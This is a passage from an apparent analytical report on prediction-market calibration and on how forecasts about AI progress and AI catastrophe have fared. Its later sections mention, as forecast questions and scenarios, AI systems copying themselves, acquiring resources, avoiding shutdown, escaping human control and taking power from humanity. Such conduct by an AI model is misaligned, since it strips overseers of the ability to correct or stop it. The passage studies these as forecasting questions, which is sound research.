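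Qiu and Qiu then used new data from July 2026 to test a simple strategy of betting against favourites in the last 12 hours, which returned 51% after fees. But this estimate comes from only 184 bets, has a 95% interval of about 2% to 103%, and leaves out the gap between buying and selling prices. A smooth correction to all prices didn't clearly improve their scores, probably because most contracts were not expensive favourites and were already close to calibrated.

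These results seem to conflict with those of Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, who found that weather favourites on Polymarket were priced about right or slightly too low. Much of the conflict probably comes from the studies' different definitions. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted only contracts costing at least 90 cents as favourites and pooled all horizons, while Qiu and Qiu found the largest errors between 70 and 90 cents, a few hours before the peak.

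The studies also differ on sports. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no clear favourite–longshot bias there, while Le found one, mainly more than a month before settlement. Moshrefi examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey and found good calibration for most of each game, but in the last ten minutes the slopes were 1.6 for basketball, 2.1 for baseball and 4.6 for ice hockey. Hockey contracts costing between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

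Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing bets pay too much to insure themselves by backing the other team. But that would make the leading team's contracts too expensive, and they were too cheap. Part of the pattern may instead come from defining "the last ten minutes" in hindsight. Suppose a hockey team is one goal behind near the end. Trades made at that point fall in the last ten minutes if the team fails to equalise, but may not if it equalises and the game goes into overtime. The last ten minutes therefore include too many trades from games in which the losing team failed to recover.

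Researchers could easily make the same mistake with contracts on AI incidents, which can settle early only with a "yes". If they group trades by time to settlement, the last week before settlement will contain too many "yes" outcomes, and prices will look too low even if traders judged the risk perfectly. Grouping trades by the time left until the original deadline avoids this.

### Money locked up for years

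Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening by a date four years away, and the platform pays no interest. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would turn $1 into $1.17 over that time. A No contract pays 99 cents on average, so it is worth buying only below 0.99 / 1.17, or about 85 cents. Betting against the event therefore beats the 4% return only if Yes costs more than about 15 cents.

In general, if the true chance is *q*, the other investment earns *r* a year and settlement is *T* years away, Yes has to cost more than

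1 − (1 − *q*) / (1 + *r*)ᵀ.

Interest from the platform greatly lowers this threshold. The last column below assumes that the platform pays 3.5% a year and that the contract's value stays close to the trader's purchase price.

| Years to settlement | Threshold without interest | Threshold with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 2 | 8.5 cents | 2.0 cents |
| 4 | 15.4 cents | 3.2 cents |
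| 10 | 33.1 cents | 7.4 cents |

So a four-year contract could trade at 10 cents even if nearly everyone knew that the chance was 1%. A few optimists willing to buy Yes at that price would be enough, because nobody gains by holding No to the end. Even if the event were impossible, the threshold would be 14.5 cents. A trader might still bet against the optimists if she expected the price to fall soon, since she could then sell without waiting four years.

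The same cost pushes high prices down, because the people betting on a likely event have the most money tied up. Maresca describes a study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction market. More than 100 days before settlement, prices of 20 and 80 cents were too close to 50% by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. But distant events are also harder to predict, so waiting costs may not have caused the whole error.

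Maresca tried to isolate the effect of waiting for settlement by simulating 400 markets, each with ten traders played by a language model. The traders had equally good information whether settlement was four days or two years away. A standard model predicted that the longer wait would move prices about 6 points towards 50%, but the wait increased the average error by only 0.72 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of that increase and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the long-dated markets from 17% to 62%.

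The small error is encouraging, but the error in real markets may be larger. Maresca left out traders with low risk tolerance because they rarely took part in pilot runs. Risk-averse people could be among the first to abandon a long-dated market. The language models also had no other long-dated markets to trade in.

Differing beliefs are a more plausible explanation than locked-up money for the errors that Le found in political markets shortly before settlement. At 4% a year, tying up 70 cents for a week costs about 0.05 cents, which is far too little to explain the 13-point error that the slope implied.

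Both platforms now pay some interest. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, but only to eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi announced the scheme in October 2024. Polymarket offers 4.00%, but as of May 2026 only on selected markets. In March 2026, it listed 13 eligible events, all concerning elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. A reader therefore has to check whether a particular AI contract qualifies.

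### Markets on AI

None of these four studies reports calibration for AI separately, and AI isn't among Le's six subjects. The closest category is "Tech" in the data that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used, which covered 3,656 settled contracts. Bets on Tech longshots lost 21% when every contract counted equally and 19% when every dollar did, though the second figure could be due to chance. Bets on Tech favourites earned about 0.8% by either measure. This suggests some compression, but a technology contract might concern a product launch next month, so the result is poor evidence about AI risk in 2035.

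Le's results are also a reason not to borrow a slope from another subject for AI. His model predicted individual combinations of subject, horizon and trade size fairly well, but it did poorly when he left out a whole subject and predicted its slopes from the others, which is what borrowing a slope for AI would involve.

Technology accounted for about 1% of the money spent on Polymarket contracts in the study, but the average technology contract attracted about $60,000, more than the average sports contract, so these markets aren't all tiny. Prices in markets with few traders need particular care because the displayed price may come from a single old trade. Suppose the highest offer to buy Yes is 2 cents and the lowest offer to sell it is 9 cents. If someone last bought at 9 cents, the latest trade gives a probability of 9%, while the midpoint gives 5.5%. More trading doesn't guarantee a better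 price. When every dollar was weighted equally, bets on longshots lost the most in the markets with the most previous trading.

Disputed wording affects the prices of unlikely events most. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and there is a 2% chance that judges would wrongly rule that it had happened, a contract that pays $1 if they rule that it happened should trade at about 3 cents, and about 2 of those cents reflect the risk of a wrong ruling.

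Contracts on combinations of events can also mislead. Moshrefi found that Kalshi's contracts on several games at once (parlays) cost more than the chances of the separate results justified, even when the separate games were priced accurately. The excess grew with the number of games. Suppose a contract on an AI breakthrough is accurately priced at 40 cents, and a contract on both the breakthrough and a later accident costs 24 cents when it should cost 20. Dividing 24 by 40 gives a 60% chance of the accident if the breakthrough happens, but the true chance is 50%. Nobody knows whether AI contracts would have the same markup, but a reader who calculates conditional probabilities from prices should allow for it.

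The value of the payout can also depend on the event. A company that would lose money in an AI accident might pay 8 cents for a contract with a 5% chance of winning, because the contract works as insurance. Its price would then overstate the risk.

A Yes contract on human extinction pays out only if everyone is dead, so it is worthless to its buyer however likely extinction is. A No contract pays out in every future in which its buyer is alive. Someone who thinks extinction has a 30% chance should therefore make the same choice between No and a savings account as someone who thinks it has no chance, since the savings would also be useless if everyone were dead. If the market pays no interest on stakes, neither of them has a reason to bet against a four-year Yes contract, even at 14 cents. The price of Yes depends on interest rates and on how many people trade for fun, so it is almost useless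 as an estimate of the probability of extinction.

### Adjusting a price

A reader can adjust a price for most other events in five steps:

1. Read the settlement rules and estimate how often a ruling would differ from what actually happened.
2. Use the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers, and note how far apart they are.
3. Find the time to settlement and the interest the platform pays, then work out which beliefs would give a trader no reason to bet.
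4. If there are calibration results for similar contracts at a similar horizon, apply their slope and intercept. Don't also subtract the cost of locked-up money, because the slope already includes its effect.
5. If there are no such results, try several plausible slopes and report the range.

Suppose an AI contract has a midpoint of 20 cents, has a year to run and pays no interest. Someone who could earn 4% elsewhere would buy Yes only if she thought the chance was above 20.8%, and No only if she thought it was below 16.8%. Forgone interest alone could therefore keep the price at 20 cents when the true chance is about 17%. Le's slopes for contracts more than a month from settlement range from 0.96 to 1.74 across the six subjects. Applying them to a price of 20 cents, without the intercepts, gives probabilities from 21% down to 8%. "Roughly 8% to 21%" is therefore a fairer summary of what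 the price can support than "20%".

Le's slopes don't help with a contract costing 3 cents, because Le excluded prices below 5 cents. If the contract settles in four years and pays no interest, a trader would buy Yes only if she thought the chance was above 3.5%. If people could still collect and spend their winnings after the disaster, the low price is some evidence that few traders with money to spare think the risk is above 3.5%. The price could stay at 3 cents even if the true risk were 0.01%, because nobody would profit from pushing it down.

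## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Most people who forecast AI progress between 2021 and 2025 underestimated it. Critics often attribute this to overconfidence. Other possible explanations are that forecasters misjudged how fast AI advances, or that a single surprise decided dozens of questions at once. The right way to correct a forecast about 2100 depends on which explanation is correct.

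### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the tournament's paper, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of forum posts, reverses the two numbers. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions, which covered weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI.

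Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores matched about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

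The forecasts did less well against two rules that need no judgement: predicting no change, and predicting that the current trend will continue. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The questions favoured both rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

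AI scores did not move slowly. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
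| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute calls the benchmark figures probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", which could mean two things. If it means a narrow band around the actual score, even a good forecaster could give a low figure. For example, a forecaster whose median is exactly right, and whose beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, gives only about 8% to the two-point band around the result. If it means a score at least as high as the actual one, an average of 9.7% shows that forecasters thought such high scores were unlikely. The second meaning is more plausible, because 43.5% would be a very high probability to put on a narrow band.

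Under either meaning, these figures don't form a calibration curve, because they cover only events that happened. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of forty events is perfectly calibrated if four of them happen, but a list of only those four would show 10% forecasts for events that all happened.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

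The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made them less wrong about the first and more wrong about the second. So these forecasters did not always underestimate new technology or bet on the status quo. The experts' better AI forecasts may reflect their hopes for their own field as much as their knowledge of it. The two groups were almost equally accurate overall, but they could still have quite different strengths, so their overall accuracy is a poor reason to trust them equally on AI.

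Earlier work also found that AI forecasts were too low. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts by AI experts and superforecasters with benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues recount that progress on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of the forecasters' predicted distributions. MATH was also one of the tournament's benchmarks, so the two findings partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

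Forecasters scored better in an earlier contest on AI, in which Metaculus collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions between December 2018 and December 2019. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the community's average Brier score was 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by then. That is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but if about 18% of the events happened, predicting 18% for every question would have scored just as well.

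### Forecasts that AI overtook in 2026

In November and December 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

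Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The hard set had 15 problems, so the two figures appear to represent five and eight correct answers, perhaps by different models or on different editions of the test. Both scores are higher than the forecast for 2026 and at least as high as the forecast for 2030.

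A reader commenting under the institute's post pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved one of the 15 problems, but had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the total that AI systems had solved. On a test this short, two more correct answers raise the score by 13 percentage points. This makes the score an unreliable measure of ability, but the experts were asked to forecast the score, and their median forecast was still far too low.

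The panel's forecasts of METR's "time horizon" were overtaken less clearly. METR is an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and its 80% time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That was above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

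Todd, who is on the panel, compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that experts had done somewhat better, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July.

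The comparison is more persuasive because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he still guessed too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He made five formal forecasts, and he counts three results inside his ranges and two far above them.

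The ranking of groups is less certain than the direction of the error, because Todd chose which forecasts to compare and company leaders seldom give probabilities in public. He suggests that events these leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive. That is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't show whether the leaders were calibrated.

### The mathematics problems

The largest apparent forecasting error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. This was the fourth round of the survey series that Grace and colleagues reported on in 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to Todd, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054.

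On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, after 88 hours of work by thousands of AI agents (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). Todd warns that mathematicians could take several years to confirm the proof. In November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of another, the Riemann Hypothesis. A claim this large needs confirmation from mathematicians, and a trade publication is a weak source for it.

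If either proof stands, the event came 28 years before the median date of 2054. But that median still puts half of the probability on earlier years, so how surprised the researchers should be depends on the probability they gave to 2026.

Other forecasters gave probabilities for nearer dates. Earlier in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports an expert panel's forecasts on an easier version of the question, which also counted AI "substantially" helping with a solution. The least optimistic quarter of the panel gave 30% by 2040, and the most optimistic quarter gave 81%. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt correctly predicted rapid progress in mathematics in 2025, but when many people make bold predictions,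 a few can be expected to come true.

The survey also shows how far researchers have revised their views. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on it, gives the year in which researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50%:

| Survey round | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

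The forecast date moved 19 years closer, which suggests that the earlier forecasts were too late. If the only new information had been the passing of time, the date should have moved later, because each year without the milestone rules out some early possibilities. Twelve of the 19 years came between 2022 and 2023, so one surprise could account for most of the change. Each round also drew different respondents. The latest analysis covers 1,580 people, with a response rate of 10%, and it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

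### Where forecasts were close or too high

The 2025 AI Digest survey, which asked for forecasts about a year ahead, had much better results. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. Some respondents also gave an 80% range, and Epoch AI reported how often these ranges contained the result. The starting values below include scores for OpenAI's o3 where they came out while the survey was open.

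| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
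| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench partly because they knew AI companies were working hard to raise their scores on it. They underestimated progress on Cybench partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

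Some of the forecasts' accuracy was luck. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Pooled, the forecasts almost exactly matched the result. OSWorld's organisers also replaced most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test that models later took was not quite the one respondents had forecast.

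The ranges are the best direct evidence on calibration. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, and the figure is 77% with the other two questions included. That is remarkably good beside the laboratory studies in which people's 90% ranges are right less than half of the time. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after first publishing its review, so the coverage for that question may be slightly out of date.)

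Between 35% and 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been the most careful respondents. More importantly, the 906 ranges concern just seven results, so they are much closer to seven independent observations than to 906. If Anthropic had released one model a month later than it did, hundreds of correct ranges could have been wrong.

The respondents also expected unusually fast progress. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, compared with 2042 for the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, but tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, still well below the actual result. Respondents who expected high-level machine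 intelligence by 2030 scored no better than the rest.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, erred in the opposite direction on benchmarks. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She too greatly underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. A general tendency to underrate AI would not explain both errors, and she notes that they are the reverse of the usual view that people underrate benchmark progress and overrate practical use.

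Forecasters have consistently underestimated what AI systems can do and what customers will pay for them, but they have not underestimated AI's wider effects on society in the same way. Respondents overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three. Todd adds that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now and were right.

### The few safety questions with answers

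Far fewer forecasts about safety have been resolved. Epoch AI counts all three of the AI Digest survey's resolved questions about OpenAI's risk levels as "yes". The median forecasts (60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for weapons) have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Without the disputed weapons question, the score improves to 0.14, so whether the forecasts beat 50% answers depends on how that question is resolved.

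Even with the weapons question included, the result is not surprising, because all three levels would rise about 12% of the time if the three forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent. Cotra thought she did fine on this part of the survey.

The reasoning behind the 30% is more informative than the score. A model could reach OpenAI's "high" level either by helping an expert invent a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known one. Many respondents argued that models were unlikely to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives to a non-expert.

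Biology specialists seem to have made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* in July 2025, and Epoch AI describes a study from that year as finding that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. Underestimating uplift matters more than misjudging a benchmark score, because a government that thinks such uplift is years away has little reason to prepare for it. But both cases depend largely on how quickly language models improved at biology, so they provide little more evidence than one case would.

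These forecasts are also about what models can do or how a company will classify them, so they provide little evidence about calibration on actual harm. A panel could be wrong by years about when a model will be able to help with a weapon and still be right about how rarely anyone will use such a weapon.

Cotra's forecasts of severe outcomes by the end of 2026 include a 10% chance that AI systems will take over nearly all research and development at a leading AI company, and a 0.5% chance that a population of AI systems will escape human control for good. If no such escape happens, that will hardly show that 0.5% was the right number, since someone who said 5% would also have given a 95% chance of no escape.

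### Experts who claimed to be certain

Direct evidence on extreme answers by AI experts is older. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Each respondent gave probabilities on four questions expected to be settled within about three years. Two were about self-driving cars, and one was about the quality of the AI company DeepMind's achievements. Depending on the conference, the fourth was either whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2 or whether fake videos would affect the American elections.

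Of the 157 experts, 41 (26%) gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future, so they treated any such answer as a fault without waiting for the outcomes. They call this test "naïve calibration".

The 26% is the share of people who claimed certainty at least once, and the share of *answers* could be much lower. If each of the 41 claimed certainty only once, those answers made up 6.5% of the total, close to the 7.8% that Moore and colleagues found in the geopolitical tournament. AI experts may therefore have been no more prone to certainty than keen amateurs.

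Some of the certain answers may also have been justified. One question was whether "level five" cars, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could, would be available by the end of 2021. Nobody was selling one by then, and an engineer who knew the state of the technology in 2018 might reasonably have put the chance well below 1%, which rounds to 0% on a form that accepts only whole percentages. Certainty about fake videos influencing an election is much harder to defend.

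Gruetzemacher and colleagues examined whether people who claimed certainty also gave different forecasts about transformative AI. The results were inconclusive. The survey is too old to show how common claims of certainty are today, but it is a reason to look for them in newer panels.

### Three explanations for the misses

Extremity bias may well have made some individual misses worse, but it is a poor explanation for misses that fall so heavily on one side. It would explain why superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold medal only a 2.3% chance, but it would also have made forecasters too sure of likely events. Many AI milestones they thought almost certain should then have failed to arrive, and published reviews mention few such cases. The ranges in the 2025 survey were also about as wide as they should have been on benchmarks.

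Directional error fits the results better than extremity bias does. Forecasts were too low in the tournament, Steinhardt's comparison and the expert panel, and almost everyone underestimated revenue. The exceptions come mainly from people who already expected AI to advance quickly.

The tournament's four AI outcomes in the table show that the forecasts were too low, but not how far to raise the next one. All four events happened, so a larger upward correction would always have scored better on them, until every forecast reached 100%. They therefore can't be used to estimate a recalibration slope or intercept.

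The remaining possibility is that forecasters made one mistake and analysts have counted it many times, as some of the specialists consulted by Astral Codex Ten believe. AI capabilities tend to rise together because the same few models set the records on most benchmarks. If a calibrated forecaster's 95% forecasts all depend on the pace of AI, the few that are wrong will tend to be wrong in the same year.

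This could happen to a sensible person. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will advance slowly and a 20% chance that it will advance quickly. She considers ten milestones, each with a 2% chance of being reached if progress is slow and a 70% chance if it is fast. She should therefore give each one a probability of about 16%.

If progress turns out fast, about seven of the ten milestones arrive. Her record then shows a stated probability of 16% and an observed frequency of 70%, which looks badly calibrated, even though her 20% chance of fast progress may have been exactly right. In this example, her ten answers contain about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A hundred milestones would raise that only to about 1.8.

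The tournament's results depend heavily on whether its four AI outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If all four depended on the same development, that chance could have been as high as 1 in 43. The evidence that the experts understood AI better is also weaker if the outcomes were linked. It favours their probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they were really one event.

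Todd's account of his own errors supports this explanation. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and about half of the projections he published in March 2025 proved too slow.

He also admits to a systematic mistake. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%. Anyone who expects scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will forecast too low on every such benchmark in its early stages, until they change their method.

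Astral Codex Ten reports that other specialists suspect a deeper fault in the superforecasters' method. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case. AI may be an unusual field where it works better to trust one big idea, the "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as developers add computing power and data. If so, the habits that made Tetlock's foxes better at forecasting politics would make them worse at forecasting AI, and they will keep underestimating its progress.

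The best evidence that the forecasters' errors were not a single case of bad luck is that they were repeated. In September 2025, the institute published its finding that forecasters had underestimated AI. Two months later, its panel still gave a median forecast of 14% for a score that reached at least 33% within weeks. But the forecast periods overlap, and the good 2025 medians fall in the middle of them, so it is an exaggeration to say that forecasters underestimated AI every year. The most likely explanation for the record so far is that superforecasters and most experts tended to err in the same direction. It is not yet clear whether a lasting fault in their method caused this, and an adviser who raised every AI forecast would be assuming that it did.

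### Data that would settle the question

Individual ranges would be more useful than another comparison of medians. The expert panel already asks for some forecasts as quarters, meaning a value with a 25% chance of the result falling below it and another with a 25% chance of the result falling above it. Analysts could count where the results fall. In the table below, the forecasters with extremity bias have ranges half as wide as they should be, and those with a directional error are too low by one standard deviation:

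| Forecasters | Below the range | Inside | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Too extreme | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| Too low | 5% | 32% | 63% |

A single correlated miss would produce results like the bottom row in one period, and might produce the opposite in the next. Researchers would need new forecasts in several separate periods to distinguish it from a lasting bias. If forecasters were equally likely to be too low or too high in each period, they would be too low five periods in a row about 3% of the time. Five years of annual surveys would be a reasonable test, provided each year's questions resolved before the next survey began.

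Choosing the benchmarks at random would also help, because it would include those where progress stalled. Asking the same forecasters about batteries or gene sequencing would show whether they misjudge AI in particular or any technology that improves exponentially.

Some of the tournament's forecasts for 2030 are a harder test than any benchmark. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave it 9%. If he does, that would count much more heavily against the superforecasters, but it would also be one more outcome that depends on the speed of AI progress since 2022.

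## Judging forecasts of AI catastrophe before the outcome is known

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 for decades, or ever if humanity goes extinct. But analysts can already check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other and whether they change over time as a rational person's would, although a forecaster can pass both checks and still be badly wrong.

### The 2022 tournament's estimates

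The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The medians for all causes together come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI alone from an overview that Hadshar wrote with the institute:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
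|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI figures in the last column come from only about 30 AI specialists, so recruiting a few different people could have changed them noticeably. All the forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT, but they aren't very different from newer ones, such as the median expert forecasts of 2% (slow progress) and 10% (rapid progress) in the institute's 2026 survey.

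How much the superforecasters and specialists disagree depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or odds. For extinction caused by AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the specialists' was 0.02%, a difference of only about 0.02 percentage points but a factor of 200 in the odds. For extinction by 2100, the difference was larger, at 2.6 points, but the factor was smaller, at about eight.

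People who gave high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear disasters. AI could make those disasters more likely, which would explain some of the correlation. But people's AI estimates may also depend partly on how worried they are in general, or on how readily they give small probabilities.

### Worried experts and sceptics

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers paid them to be persuasive. Perhaps the participants had too many other questions to discuss. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up study on AI alone, which the institute ran in April and May 2023.

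The study had 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided the field is.

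Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it caused extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

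The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of agreement.

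The groups also looked for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

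The answer can matter more than this small average narrowing suggests. A rational person's current probability is the average of the probabilities she might hold after hearing the answer, weighted by how likely she considers each answer. So if two people agree on how likely a "yes" is, the average gap between them can't shrink at all.

Rosenberg and colleagues give figures for a concerned person and a sceptic who each have a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". Suppose, a little artificially, that both have the same question, such as whether an AI system will try to escape and be easily stopped. A "yes" would alarm the sceptic and reassure the concerned person.

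| | Now | After a "yes" (20% likely) | After a "no" (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Gap | 24 points | 2.8 points | 29.3 points |

A "yes" would almost end the disagreement, but the average gap is still 24 points. So the 5% result doesn't rule out evidence before 2030 that could bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute argues in its summary of the study that if one question could be expected to settle much of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

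Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, so by the participants' own account, surprisingly high benchmark scores should not have changed their estimates of catastrophe much. The concerned group cared more about alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

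The two sides were much closer on a broader question. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad over the next thousand years. Those odds differ by a factor of only 1.6, compared with about 200 for existential catastrophe by 2100. The broader question had both a later deadline and a wider range of outcomes, so it's unclear which difference did more to narrow the gap.

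Much of the dispute is about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics seem to expect people to remain in charge for centuries after AI outperforms them at nearly all mental work. Some of them argued that physical abilities matter too and that many odd tasks will still need people. The institute lists the long delay as a question for further research.

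Definitions may explain some of the remaining gap. The study's definition of existential catastrophe excludes a scenario in which AI systems take all power from humanity but leave people alive and the economy running. One reader commenting on the institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

### Which side is more extreme?

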